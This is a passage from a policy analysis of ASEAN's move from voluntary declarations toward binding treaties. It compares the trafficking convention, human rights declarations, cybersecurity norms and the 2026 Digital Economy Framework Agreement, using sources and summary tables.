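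The leaders adopted a similar declaration on migrant workers in January 2007, and it called for a further ASEAN instrument. Negotiations on that instrument took about ten years. Indonesia and the Philippines, which send many workers abroad, wanted a binding text, while Malaysia and Singapore, which employ many foreign workers, did not. They also disagreed about whether to cover undocumented workers and workers' families. In November 2017 the leaders signed the ASEAN Consensus on the Protection and Promotion of the Rights of Migrant Workers, which is not binding and makes much of its protection subject to each country's own laws. A voluntary action plan for carrying out the Consensus followed.

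Trafficking divides ASEAN's members in much the same way, so opposed national interests alone do not explain the difference. Yusran (2017), in *The ASEAN Convention Against Trafficking in Persons*, cites US and UN reports that generally describe Singapore, Brunei and Malaysia as countries of transit and destination. They describe Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Myanmar, the Philippines and Vietnam as countries of origin and transit, and Thailand as both origin and destination.

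The two texts burden different people, however. A trafficking convention requires governments to punish criminals, who take no part in the negotiations, and in return governments get help from other countries' police and courts. A binding text on migrant workers would have required receiving governments to raise costs for their own employers, including families with foreign domestic workers, mostly for the benefit of other countries' citizens. Treating trafficking as a crime also suits the ASEAN Way, since a court can convict a trafficker without judging a government.

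Most members had also already accepted the main trafficking duties. The UN's protocol on trafficking took effect in December 2003, before ASEAN adopted its first trafficking declaration, and by 2017 every ASEAN member except Brunei had ratified it, according to Global Initiative (2017). The ASEAN convention's definition of trafficking follows the UN protocol's almost word for word. Singapore had done most of the legal work before it ratified the ASEAN convention. It enacted its own trafficking law in March 2015 and joined the UN protocol that September, according to The Diplomat's *Singapore Ratifies ASEAN Anti-Trafficking Pact* (2016). Brunei was the last to ratify the ASEAN convention. Only Indonesia and the Philippines, among the ten members, had ratified the UN convention on migrant workers when ASEAN adopted its Consensus, so a binding ASEAN text could have created new duties for the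 other eight.

Trafficking also drew stronger outside pressure. The US State Department grades countries on trafficking every year, and a country in the lowest tier can lose some American aid. In 2014 it moved Thailand and Malaysia to that tier. In 2015 journalists exposed slavery on fishing boats supplying foreign markets, and Malaysian authorities found 139 grave sites at camps where traffickers had held migrants. The leaders signed the convention six months later. These events may have hurried them, but ASEAN had already been working on trafficking for more than a decade.

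Donors also paid for some of the cooperation. Australia funds a counter-trafficking programme with ASEAN that supported a workshop on trafficking in October 2025. But outside money does not seem to be enough to produce a binding convention. AICHR records that Australia also supported the Commission's work on the environment and on the rights to development and peace, which led only to declarations.

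All these differences favoured a binding text on trafficking, so we cannot tell from two cases how much each one mattered. The UN protocol does make the 2015 convention weaker evidence of hardening, because the convention largely repeated duties that most ASEAN members already had under global law.

### What the trafficking convention requires, and who checks

The convention's clearest duties concern criminal law, and a lawyer could check most of them against a country's criminal code. Under the signed text (ASEAN, 2015), each party must make it a crime to traffic people or to attempt, assist or organise trafficking. Penalties must be higher in aggravated cases, such as those where the victim is a child or the offender is a public official. Parties must also outlaw money laundering, bribery and obstruction of justice connected with trafficking. A country that refuses to extradite a suspect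 only because the suspect is its citizen must put the case to its own prosecutors if the requesting country asks.

The convention also adds some protection for victims. A country must have procedures for identifying them, must accept another member's finding that someone is a victim, and must not "unreasonably" hold identified victims in detention. But a government need only consider letting victims stay in the country, and need only consider not prosecuting them for offences directly related to their trafficking. Protection from prosecution matters a great deal to people whom traffickers force to run online scams, since the police may treat them as fraudsters.

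Yusran sees a growing trend in ASEAN's treaties of combining hard and soft duties so that more states will ratify sooner. The convention's quick entry into force fits that explanation, although most of its members had already accepted similar duties. This compromise left the provisions on victims with some of the weakest wording. In June 2025, ten years after the signing, ASEAN launched a voluntary guideline on not punishing victims, which filled in some of what the convention had left open. The Commission held a workshop on the guideline with ASEAN's crime officials that October.

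The same crime officials monitor the convention through their regular meeting, the Senior Officials Meeting on Transnational Crime. They review how well members are carrying it out and report to ministers, so they help to assess their own governments. A party may not pass on information it receives under the convention without the written consent of the government that supplied it. Governments settle disputes by consultation and negotiation, as they do under the haze treaty.

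ASEAN members could have followed other models. Under the Council of Europe's 2005 trafficking convention, a group of independent experts visits countries and publishes its findings. Even the UN protocol lets a party take an unresolved dispute to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice, unless one of the governments has opted out, as several ASEAN members have. The ASEAN convention is weaker than the UN protocol on this point. Yusran calls for a stronger compliance mechanism, and Human Trafficking Search's *ASEAN & ACTIP* proposes a regional monitoring body or tribunal.

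| | 2012 Declaration | 2017 Consensus on migrant workers | Trafficking convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it legally binding? | No | No | Yes, on states |
| Is it in force for those who matter most? | Not applicable | Not applicable | Yes, for all ten signatories since April 2020 |
| Is the duty precise enough to break? | Barely | Barely | On criminal law, yes; on victims, partly |
| Can a third party rule on a breach? | No | No | Not on a government's breach |
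| Has a breach cost anyone anything? | No | No | No known cost to a government |

National courts can punish traffickers for breaking the national laws that the convention requires, but there is no procedure against a government that fails to pass or enforce those laws.

### How an environmental treaty became a declaration

In 2022 the Commission began planning a regional text on environmental rights. It set up a working group in 2023, which held its first four meetings between August 2023 and May 2024 (Plantilla, 2025, *Drafting the ASEAN Declaration on the Right to Environment*). Unusually for ASEAN, campaigners took part in the drafting, including three young activists.

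The original idea was a binding treaty. Bon told Solhi (2025) that some governments resisted because their national laws did not meet international standards, and that the Commission's members then agreed on declarations instead. Treaties are often meant to change national laws, so this objection amounts to a preference for keeping existing laws. Most governments had already accepted the international standard on trafficking, but there was no equivalent UN treaty on the right to a healthy environment, which the UN General Assembly had recognised only in a non-binding resolution in 2022.

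Members gave up on a binding agreement early. The draft that the working group released for public comment in March 2024 was already a declaration, so campaigners had to argue for better wording in a non-binding document. According to Entwistle, the drafters cut a 17-page binding framework to a seven-page declaration.

Campaigners also cared about the wording. The March 2024 draft included a right to an "affordable, effective and enforceable remedy" from a court or other authority, and a provision for governments to consider a rapid response system for threats against environmental campaigners. By late 2024 the public draft referred to indigenous peoples as "ethnic communities" and did not use the UN's term for those campaigners, "environmental human rights defenders". Bon told Tan that governments disagreed about "indigenous communities" because they had different policies and definitions.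 Bon also pointed out that the final text used the word "safe", which is still contested at the UN. The 2012 Declaration had already used the word, so the gain was limited.

ASEAN's leaders adopted the ASEAN Declaration on the Right to a Safe, Clean, Healthy and Sustainable Environment at their October 2025 summit in Kuala Lumpur, along with a declaration on the rights to development and peace. Tan reported that Greenpeace welcomed the environmental text but criticised its lack of clear obligations, measurable targets and enforcement. Greenpeace also objected that it left out companies' responsibilities and the cross-border nature of the region's environmental problems, which would include haze. Max Han, a young activist on the working group, told Entwistle that campaigners had pushed for even a non-binding text because it would give them a frame of reference.

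Any practical effect now depends on a regional plan of action. AICHR agreed in February 2026 on how to develop one and was still working on it in July. A detailed plan could at least set deadlines, as the 1997 haze plan did. But AICHR relies on other ASEAN bodies to carry out a plan, Bon told Tan, because "we do not have the hands and feet to do the implementation."

### Binding conventions by 2030

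Bon, the Commission's chair, wanted it to go further. Chan (2025) reported in August that the Commission would propose legally binding human rights instruments within five years. Bon said it had been discussing binding conventions on women, children and people with disabilities for some years. Bon also wanted a formal procedure for making statements about violations and urging governments to stop them. Wilt called the proposal a bold ambition, but warned that a binding treaty might be so weak that it strengthened state control.

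The plan that the foreign ministers approved on 9 July 2025 promises less than Bon did. Its most relevant entry provides for "initiatives to develop instruments, conventions or declarations" on human rights issues that have "matured", but the expected output is a set of recommendations on what such texts might contain. The work runs through all five years of the plan, with no date for a draft. The Commission could complete it by 2030 without anyone drafting a treaty, and could recommend another declaration instead.

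Women, children and people with disabilities are nonetheless sensible subjects to start with. Every ASEAN member has ratified the UN conventions on all three, so a regional text could build on duties they have already accepted, as the trafficking convention did. But it would offer governments less, because there would be no foreign suspects to extradite and the duties would concern how governments treat their own people. If a new convention mostly repeated UN law, its main value would be regional monitoring, and ASEAN's members left independent monitoring out of the trafficking convention.

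In its report on the year to June 2026, AICHR described a "gradual shift from regional norm-setting towards implementation". Its summaries of its February and May 2026 meetings mention follow-up to the two new declarations and a system for monitoring the five-year plan, but no work on a binding convention.

The change of chair is probably only part of the explanation. AICHR's *Priority Programmes/Activities 2026* (2025) includes implementing existing ASEAN texts in its first focus area, and the foreign ministers approved it while Malaysia was still chair. The five-year plan remains in place, so the Commission could still propose a convention. But the ministers never committed to adopting one, and a chair who wanted to revive the idea would need every government's representative to agree.

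### Can lawyers use a declaration in court?

Bon argues that declarations can have legal effects even though they do not bind governments. Bon said on a Malaysian podcast that lawyers in Thai or Lao courts should use the 2025 declarations. According to Peter (2025), Bon added that Malaysian lawyers had already used the 2012 Declaration and that judges had noted Malaysia's agreement to it. This would offer a way to enforce ASEAN's declarations through national courts instead of ASEAN's own institutions, but Bon did not name a judgment.

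Bon's claim about Malaysia describes what has happened, while the remarks about Thailand and Laos concern what lawyers ought to do. The claim is also fairly modest, since Bon told Solhi that the declarations have no legal power in court but could support an argument. A judge interpreting a vague constitutional right can consult a text the government has endorsed without treating it as law, much as judges sometimes consult foreign rulings.

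The importance of a ruling that cited the Declaration would depend on whether the Declaration affected the result. If a judge mentioned it after reaching the same result from the constitution, it would have changed little. It would matter much more if a judge read a right to life as including clean air because the government had accepted a right to a clean environment in ASEAN. Until someone identifies a judgment like that, Bon's account is a lawyer's testimony that judges have listened, which is weaker evidence than a case in which the Declaration affected the ruling.

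Bon's proposals for Malaysia also suggest that the declarations are not enough. Bon wants the country to recognise the right to a healthy environment in its constitution and to require the consent of indigenous communities before projects go ahead on their land, so that the communities could sue if developers ignored the rule. The legal duty and the court would then come from national law. The American Declaration of 1948 gained legal weight without becoming a treaty, but it had the Inter-American Court to interpret it, and ASEAN has no comparable court.

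Bon would also like ASEAN's governments to cite the commitments in their human rights declarations during trade talks, when they ask for better terms or more support. The United States and the European Union set human rights standards for suppliers and have sometimes banned imports over alleged abuses. For exporters in the region, these bans are a more immediate penalty than anything in ASEAN's human rights texts, and they enforce American and European standards.

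## Cybersecurity: voluntary norms that have stayed voluntary

Cyberattacks cross borders more easily than smoke does. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, has hit an Indonesian government data centre, and attackers have demanded US$10 million from Malaysia's main airport company. ASEAN's latest cybersecurity strategy (ASEAN, 2026) lists both attacks. Over the past decade, ASEAN members have responded with strategies, a checklist and a shared response team. Since 2018 they have also endorsed eleven voluntary UN norms on how governments should behave in cyberspace, but they have not turned any of this into a regional treaty.

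### Eleven norms, accepted in principle

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on eleven norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly endorsed them by consensus. Under these norms, for example, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts carried out by computer. They should not attack the computer emergency response teams (CERTs) that other countries rely on to deal with attacks, or knowingly support anyone who does. They should also respond when another state asks for help because someone is attacking its critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

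Some of these norms are quite precise. If someone could prove that a government had hacked a neighbour's response team, that would clearly breach the norm. The norm about territory is looser because it includes the word "knowingly", and a government that monitors its networks badly may not know what is happening on them.

The norms supplement existing law. UN experts agreed in 2013 that international law applies to states' use of computers, as the Stimson Center's *Fostering Cyber Accountability in Southeast Asia* explains. A cyberattack serious enough to count as a use of force would therefore breach the UN Charter. How the law applies to lesser attacks is much less settled. *Southeast Asia's Cybersecurity Trajectory Beyond the UN OEWG* (2025), from the Singapore research school RSIS, lists clearer positions on international law among the region's priorities.

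In April 2018 ASEAN's leaders recognised a need for members to adopt "common, voluntary and nonbinding norms". That September the ministers responsible for cybersecurity subscribed "in principle" to all eleven UN norms and agreed to focus on building members' capacity to apply them, according to Cybil Portal's *Supporting the Implementation of the UN Norms of Responsible State Behaviour*. ASEAN was the first regional body to subscribe to them, although the UN's own experts had failed the year before to agree on how to carry them out (RSIS, 2018). The norms suited the ASEAN Way because each government could decide for itself how to apply them.

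### What the follow-up asks of members

ASEAN's cybersecurity strategies mainly set out work for its joint bodies. By June 2025, members had completed 17 of the 19 initiatives in the 2021 to 2025 strategy and partly completed the other two. But the initiatives were not demanding. The only one listed under norms implementation was to draw up a matrix of planned activities, which members adopted in November 2021, two months before their digital ministers endorsed the strategy. One of the two unfinished initiatives was a framework for coordinating the protection of critical infrastructure, which might have brought members closer to common rules.

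The successor, for 2026 to 2030, lists "potential initiatives", including a guideline for reporting software flaws and feasibility studies on regional crisis response and a common security baseline. Members might "consider" a statement that response teams are neutral emergency services nobody should attack, though the UN norm already covers this. They can also share periodic reviews of their progress on the norms with an ASEAN committee or the UN. A member that did none of this would miss some useful training and have little to report, but it would not break any commitment.

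The norms checklist, which members finished in September 2024, is more concrete because it divides each norm into steps for policy, operational, technical, legal and diplomatic officials. For the norm about territory, the steps include setting up a national response team, monitoring threats and training police. If an attack appears to come from another country, the affected state should notify that country's government, which should acknowledge the notice and make every reasonable effort to help establish whether a wrongful act has occurred. This procedure partly closes the gap left by the word "knowingly", because a government that has received a notice can no longer claim it was unaware.

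Acknowledging a notice does not, however, mean agreeing with its contents. ASEAN (2025) also says in its introduction that governments "do not need to implement all steps", only to consider them in line with their priorities and capacities. A government that ignores the checklist faces no penalty.

The third element is the ASEAN Regional CERT, a response team that shares information among the national teams and runs training and exercises. Members began drafting its operating framework in October 2022, endorsed it in February 2023 and opened the team's office in October 2024, according to *Singapore and ASEAN Member States Deepen Commitment to Enhance Collective Cybersecurity*, from Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA. Singapore hosts the team and will spend up to US$10.1 million on it over ten years, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Regional CERT Launched in Singapore*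 (2024).

The response team took two years to set up, while the haze centre that members promised in their 2002 treaty still had not opened in November 2026. The team needed no ratifications, and one rich member offered to pay. But it has no authority over the national teams it coordinates, so a member that withheld information about an attack would face no formal consequence.

### Why there is no regional treaty

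The obvious obstacle is attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack. Singapore's haze law can rely on satellite images and land maps because a fire has a physical location. A hacker can work through hijacked computers in several countries and use tools that many criminals share, so the first evidence may point to the wrong place. Naming a culprit is also a political choice. In the checklist, members suggest that each government write an attribution framework covering, among other questions, whether a formal attribution is in the state's interest.

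*After the Checklist* (Priyandita, 2026), published by the regional security network APLN, argues that ASEAN's norms will remain declarations until members can jointly attribute attacks. It proposes that willing members pool their forensic skills and begin with attacks by criminals and proxies. Starting with criminals makes sense, because few governments will defend a ransomware gang. But the group could not issue a finding in ASEAN's name without consensus, and the ASEAN Minus X formula, which lets some members proceed before others, covers only economic commitments.

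Capacity is another obstacle. Priyandita calls it "starkly uneven" across the eleven members, some of which have mature national cyber agencies while others are only starting to build one. A strict treaty would immediately put the weakest members in breach, and one that every member could meet might add little. ASEAN handled the same problem in its haze treaty by keeping the duties vague.

Governments also have a reason to reject limits that a third party could apply to them, because they may want to spy on a neighbour or retaliate after an attack. This is an inference from their interests, since they seldom give it as a reason for avoiding a treaty. Governments also disagree about what the rules should be. China promotes "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state may control the internet inside its borders for the sake of national security, and Clingendael Spectator's *Promoting stability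 in ASEAN's cyberspace* finds this idea particularly attractive to many ASEAN countries. A government that holds this view may want a treaty to cover online speech as well as hacking.

The great powers disagree about treaties too. The United States and the European Union were content with the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's computer crime treaty from the early 2000s. Russia objected to it and in 2017 proposed a UN treaty instead. In 2019 the General Assembly voted to start talks on one, with 88 states in favour, 58 against and 34 abstaining. ASEAN holds regular cyber talks with the United States, China, Russia, India and Australia, and the terms of reference limit these talks to exchanging views, not advocating positions. A regional treaty would make it harder for ASEAN to stay neutral.

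These obstacles do not make a regional treaty impossible, since the African Union has a cyber convention. In Southeast Asia, a consensus rule added to them by letting any one member stop the process.

### Binding duties by other routes

National law has moved faster. By ASEAN's count, at least six members have adopted binding rules to protect critical information infrastructure. Vietnam's law dates from 2018 and Thailand's from 2019. Indonesia issued a presidential regulation in 2022. Brunei and Malaysia followed with laws in 2024, and Singapore amended its existing law the same year. Cambodia and Laos have drafts, and a Philippine bill was still before Congress. ASEAN's list does not include Myanmar or Timor-Leste.

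Under Singapore's law, for example, operators of essential systems must report attacks, assess their risks and undergo audits, and they can face fines of up to S$100,000 or two years in prison, according to a 2018 analysis summarised in *What you need to know about the Singapore Cybersecurity Bill, 2018* (Lee, 2026).

The UN norms probably did not prompt the earliest of these laws, because laws take time to prepare and Singapore and Vietnam passed theirs in the same year that ASEAN's ministers subscribed to the norms. The norms might have influenced the later laws, but governments worried about ransomware had reason enough to pass them. National laws bind companies and agencies inside a country but do not make its government answerable to its neighbours. ASEAN's digital economy agreement, signed in November 2026, also has clauses on cybersecurity, but it is mainly about trade.

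The other route is the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 and states began signing in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. Parties must outlaw offences such as unauthorised access to computers, interference with data and computer fraud. They must also help one another preserve electronic evidence, run a 24-hour contact point and cooperate on extradition. Human rights groups and technology companies object that the convention covers too many offences and leaves safeguards largely to each government.

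By October 2026 nine of ASEAN's eleven members, all but Singapore and Myanmar, had signed the UN Cybercrime Convention. Indonesia signed only in late September (Lai, 2026, *Indonesia signs UN treaty to combat, prevent cybercrime*). Vietnam, which hosted the signing ceremony, is the only member to have ratified it, following its president's decision of 7 April 2026 (VOVWORLD, *Vietnam deposits instrument of ratification of Cybercrime Convention with UN*).

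The UN Cybercrime Convention takes effect ninety days after the fortieth ratification. Seventy-one states and the European Union signed it at the Hanoi ceremony, and GI-TOC, a research network on organised crime, said then that reaching forty "should not take long". More than a year later, Propp (2026) counted 96 signatories and three ratifications, by Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam, in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The United States had not signed. Russia plans to ratify with reservations because it wanted a treaty against "extremism" and "subversion" and the convention instead covers hacking and fraud, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*.

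Two of the three ratifying states, Azerbaijan and Qatar, have rejected the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice over disputes, and Qatar has also opted out of the articles on child sexual abuse and intimate images. A conference of the parties will review how states carry out the convention, but in January 2026 governments could not agree on the conference's rules. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that the proposals under discussion included restrictions on mentioning the situation in particular countries. Such restrictions would make it hard for outside groups to point out a breach.

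The convention would not make the eleven norms binding even if all of ASEAN ratified it, because it deals with crimes that people commit and the norms are about how governments behave. As with ASEAN's trafficking convention, governments have accepted duties to punish criminals more readily than limits on their own conduct.

### Can norms work without law?

Defenders of the norms can reply that a voluntary text can also change behaviour, by giving officials a common vocabulary and a list of things to do without waiting for ratifications. The speed of the regional response team supports them, as does some evidence of activity. By mid-2025 a Japanese-backed centre in Thailand had trained 2,741 officials, and a centre in Singapore had trained 2,033 senior officials. In October 2025 Singapore hosted 36 responders for the twentieth annual drill for ASEAN's response teams, according to CSA's *CERTs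 from ASEAN Member States Gather in Singapore for the First Time* (2025). Observers cited by the OECD say that sharing information and good practice has already improved basic security awareness among institutions.

This is decent evidence of cooperation but weak evidence that the norms changed anything. The annual drills began about a decade before the UN experts wrote the norms, so the norms did not prompt them. Trainee numbers measure effort, and being aware of a norm is not the same as following it. Better evidence would be a case in which a government stopped an attack from its territory because of the norm, after another member reported it. ASEAN's 2026 strategy reports completed initiatives and people trained, but no such case.

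The reply is also more convincing for norms on cooperation than for norms against attacking other countries. Response teams gain from exchanging warnings, so they have a reason to cooperate without any threat of punishment. Governments that follow the norms against attacks give up something they might want, and those that cheat may never be caught, so attribution and penalties matter most for these norms. Priyandita warns that even the checklist could become an annual box-ticking ritual if members recite it without funding the work.

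### The five questions

| | UN norms and ASEAN's checklist | National laws on critical infrastructure | UN cybercrime convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it legally binding? | No | Yes, on operators | Only once in force |
| Is it in force for those who matter most? | Not applicable | At least six of eleven members have adopted rules | No; three of the forty ratifications needed, one from ASEAN |
| Is the duty precise enough to break? | Partly; the norm on response teams is | Yes, in Singapore's law | Mostly, on criminal law |
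| Can a third party rule on a breach? | No | Yes, national courts, but not on a government's duties to its neighbours | Yes, once in force, unless a party has opted out |
| Has a breach cost anyone anything? | No known cost | Unclear; Singapore's law allows fines and prison | No |

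## Digital trade: a binding agreement signed in November 2026

ASEAN's members have gone beyond voluntary texts in digital trade, unlike in cybersecurity. On 14 November 2026, ministers from all eleven members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Metro Manila. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) describes it as ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It grew out of voluntary frameworks and a weaker treaty, so it is a case of hardening. How far it hardened depends on the wording of its articles, which governments did not release when they signed.

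### Frameworks, template contracts and a first treaty

ASEAN's ministers adopted a framework on personal data protection in 2016 and another on digital data governance in 2018. Both set out principles and created no legal duties. In January 2021 the ministers approved model contractual clauses, which are template terms that a company can use when it sends personal data to a business in another member state. No company has to use them, but two companies that sign them owe each other duties under contract law and can sue each other in a national court. A text that binds no government can therefore produce enforceable duties between firms, but it cannot stop a government from forbidding the transfer.

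ASEAN's members had already signed a treaty on digital trade, the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, in January 2019. It took effect in December 2021. They agreed to work towards fewer barriers to the flow of information. They also agreed not to require one another's companies to keep servers in the country, but only "subject to their respective laws and regulations". A government with a law requiring local storage (data localisation) could therefore keep it. This fits quite well with Abdul Aziz and Dehousse's finding that many ASEAN treaties differ little in substance from political texts.

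The new agreement, DEFA, began as an item in a voluntary plan, the Bandar Seri Begawan Roadmap, which members adopted in 2021 to help their economies recover from the pandemic. ASEAN (2025) describes DEFA as the roadmap's "penultimate action item". Unlike ASEAN's cybersecurity strategies, the roadmap included a treaty for officials to negotiate. Ministers brought the preparations forward and opened talks on 3 September 2023.

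### Nearly three years of talks

ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023), the ministers' negotiating mandate, made cross-border data flows and data protection a topic of their own, with the aim of making the flows easier. It listed AI as an example under "Cooperation on Emerging Topics", where the aim was to set up ways for regulators to cooperate on standards. So before the first round of negotiations, governments had put AI among the subjects for cooperation rather than common rules.

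On 24 October 2025, after fourteen rounds under Thailand's leadership, ministers announced that they had substantially concluded the talks. But negotiators were still working on the remaining issues at their eighteenth meeting, on 9 March 2026, according to The Manila Times' *Asean digital economy agreement nears completion* (2026). On 7 May ministers told senior economic officials to settle the rest, and ASEAN (2026) announced that the officials had done so in Manila between 27 and 29 May.

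The articles on data flows and payments probably took longest to negotiate. A government that promises to let data leave the country may have to change its privacy, banking or security laws, and payments also involve central banks. Cooperation on AI or cyberattacks mostly requires officials to meet and exchange information. *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2026), written in November 2025 by analysts at JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, fits this explanation. It describes the AI provisions as cooperation and the sharing of good practice, without binding obligations. On cybersecurity, JETRO's analysts expected members to share information and help one another with incidents, but not to adopt common security standards.

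A treaty that is easy to agree on can still impose strong duties. The trafficking convention has precise duties on criminal law, but most members had already accepted them at the UN. They had no such shared standard on AI. JETRO points out that most members had no AI law, so a treaty could not simply repeat existing practice, and leaving out precise duties was the quickest way to agree. Slow bargaining can also produce weak duties, since governments can spend months on the wording of an exception.

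### What the articles probably require

Officials and reporters described the agreement before its text was public. According to 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), a Taiwanese report, the Philippine and Malaysian news agencies and Singapore's trade ministry had not published the text by 15 November, although the ministry had expected to release it at the signing. The two agencies listed different contents after hearing the same minister speak. Any account of which articles use "shall" and which use "shall endeavour" therefore relies on official summaries, forecasts and the treaties that negotiators probably copied.

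The clearest obligation is probably a ban on customs duties on digital transmissions, such as downloaded software or streamed films. An analysis for British technology companies on Wired-Gov reports that the agreement makes this ban permanent, whereas WTO members have only agreed to temporary ones. Breaches are easy to detect because a government has to charge a tariff to break the rule. The ban also limits Indonesia, which had prepared for the option of charging such duties by adding digital goods to its tariff schedule in 2018, at a rate of zero.

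The data rules are harder to judge. The same analysis expected limits on "unnecessary" data localisation, and the strength of that duty depends on who decides what is necessary. Under the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a trade pact that ten ASEAN members signed in 2020 with China, Japan and three other countries, each government decides for itself. JETRO expects DEFA to do the same, and expects Indonesia, Vietnam and Thailand to keep their localisation rules. RCEP forbids governments to use such rules for arbitrary discrimination, which JETRO doesn't mention, but its members excluded the chapter on electronic commerce from the pact's dispute procedure, so no panel can rule that a government has gone too far.

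Rajah & Tann Asia's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, a law firm's summary from before the signing, lists source code protection among the agreement's subjects. Clauses protecting source code, the instructions programmers write, usually stop a government from demanding a foreign company's code as a condition of selling in the country. JETRO expects an exception for national security that governments could use without facing a dispute. It also compares the clause to RCEP's language, but RCEP only names source code as a subject for future discussion. A binding duty would be new for most ASEAN members, though Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam already have one under the trans-Pacific trade pact, the CPTPP.

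The source code clause could affect AI more than the clause on AI. A regulator that wants to check how a foreign company's model works may need to see its code. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada protects source code but lets regulators demand it for a specific investigation. If ASEAN's negotiators left out a similar exception, a regulator that demanded code for a safety inspection could breach the agreement.

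The most likely model for DEFA's AI clause is the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore. VCCI's *How ASEAN is testing the concept of digital multilateralism* compares DEFA with this agreement, among others. Under the partnership agreement, governments "shall endeavour" to promote ethical and governance frameworks for AI. This is a legal duty, but a government could meet it by publishing a voluntary guide, which ASEAN's members had already done together.

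Even companies that wanted a strong agreement asked for soft wording on some points. EU ABC (2025), which represents European business in the region, sent suggestions to negotiators. It wanted a firm ban on members using data localisation as a cybersecurity tool, but asked only that they "endeavour" to recognise one another's digital identities.

Governments had not made public how they would settle disputes about the agreement. Earlier treaties suggest which duties might be excluded. The agreement between Chile, New Zealand and Singapore provides for arbitration, but not over its articles on data transfers and the location of servers. If ASEAN's negotiators followed that example, members could bring cases over the less sensitive duties but not over the ones that companies care about most. If they wrote no procedure for the agreement, disputes would go to ASEAN's procedure for economic disputes,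 which has never been used.

### When it takes effect

On the day of the signing, Singapore's trade ministry said the agreement would replace the 2019 treaty and enter into force 180 days later, which would be 13 May 2027. *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026) gives the same period. JETRO had forecast that the agreement would enter into force in late 2027 or 2028, after national ratifications. Before the signing, Marie Sherylyn Aquia, a Philippine trade official, said that each country would have to approve the agreement domestically and that the Philippines would have to ratify it (BusinessWorld).

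The 180-day figure is more reliable for the agreement as a whole, because Singapore's ministry had the signed text, while JETRO made its forecast a year before that text existed. The date each country is bound may still depend on when it ratifies. Daily Guardian's *ASEAN completes landmark digital economy deal talks* reported that members would start their domestic procedures before signing, so some may have already done much of the work needed to ratify.

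ASEAN's older trade treaties show that the date DEFA takes effect depends on the exact wording of its clauses. The 2009 goods agreement gave members 180 days to complete their approvals, but they missed the deadline and the treaty took effect almost fifteen months after signing. The later services agreement took effect in April 2021, exactly 180 days after the last signature. If DEFA works like the services agreement, it will start on 13 May 2027 whether or not every parliament has finished. If it works like the goods agreement, one slow parliament could delay it for every member. Singapore's unconditional statement suggests that DEFA will follow the services agreement, but only the final clauses can settle this.

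The Philippines chaired the signing, but a delay in its ratification would not be surprising. It signed RCEP in November 2020, and its Senate did not approve the pact until February 2023.

| | Model contractual clauses (2021) | E-commerce agreement (2019) | DEFA (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it legally binding? | Only on companies that sign them | Yes, on states | Yes, on states, once in force |
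| Is it in force for those who matter most? | Not applicable | Yes, until DEFA replaces it | No; expected on 13 May 2027 |
| Is the duty precise enough to break? | Yes, between companies | Barely, on data | Probably on customs duties; doubtful on data and AI |
| Can a third party rule on a breach? | Yes, a national court | On paper, an ASEAN panel | Not yet public |
| Has a breach cost anyone anything? | No known case | No | Not applicable yet |

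### Why governments agreed to a treaty

Each government that opens its digital market gets its own companies easier access to ten others. A haze agreement offers no such exchange, because Indonesia would bear most of the cost of preventing fires and its neighbours would get much of the benefit. Digital trade rules still restrict governments that want control over data, which may be why the data articles took longest.

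Businesses resisted the haze treaty in Indonesia but supported this agreement. Companies complain about having to follow eleven sets of rules, and GovInsider's *ASEAN member states come to agreement on DEFA* stresses how much the cost of complying has held back small firms.

To promote the treaty, ASEAN officials said that the region's digital economy would reach about US$1 trillion by 2030 on its current path and could reach US$2 trillion with the agreement. These figures can help a trade minister win over a finance ministry, but they are a weak estimate of what the agreement will do. If it takes effect in May 2027, it would have less than four years to double the sector's projected size, and many of its provisions will start later. The digital economy's current size is also uncertain. Cepeda cites a report by Google, Temasek and Bain that puts it at US$368 billion in 2026 and above US$1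 trillion only by 2035, while Cristina Roque, the Philippine trade minister, said at the signing that it was already worth about US$1 trillion. They may be counting different things, since ASEAN (2024) notes in the summary of its own study that international organisations define the digital economy in both broad and narrow ways.

Deadlines helped too, because each chair wanted a result before its year ended. Malaysia made the substantial conclusion of the talks a priority for 2025, and the Philippines made the signing a priority for 2026. The ministers' order of 7 May came six months before the summit where they planned to sign. Governments can meet a signing deadline by softening the text, whereas the 2020 deadline for a haze-free region, which members missed, required them to reduce smoke.

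Phased entry was probably the main reason the slower members signed. The agreement lets countries that are ready start an initiative while others join later. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, told Cepeda that this lets ASEAN progress "not at the slowest member". This is in effect ASEAN Minus X, which negotiators on human rights and cybersecurity could not use. Digital trade had all of these conditions at once, so one successful treaty cannot show which of them was necessary.

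### The case for low expectations

As an example of phased entry, Gan said that countries prepared to allow data flows in particular sectors could work together, subject to safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. Phased entry also gives sceptics their best argument, because the first governments to join will presumably be those whose rules are already fairly open, while those with strict localisation rules wait. The haze treaty had the same problem until Indonesia joined.

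JETRO expects Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia to move quickly and the less developed members to need transition periods of five to ten years. It advises Japanese companies to treat the provisions on AI and source code as political commitments and to prepare for rules that still differ between countries. JETRO based its forecast on an unfinished text, and the agreement will apparently take effect sooner than it expected. But Gan acknowledged that members differ widely in digital infrastructure, regulations and business readiness, and the OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* finds that they are unevenly prepared for AI.

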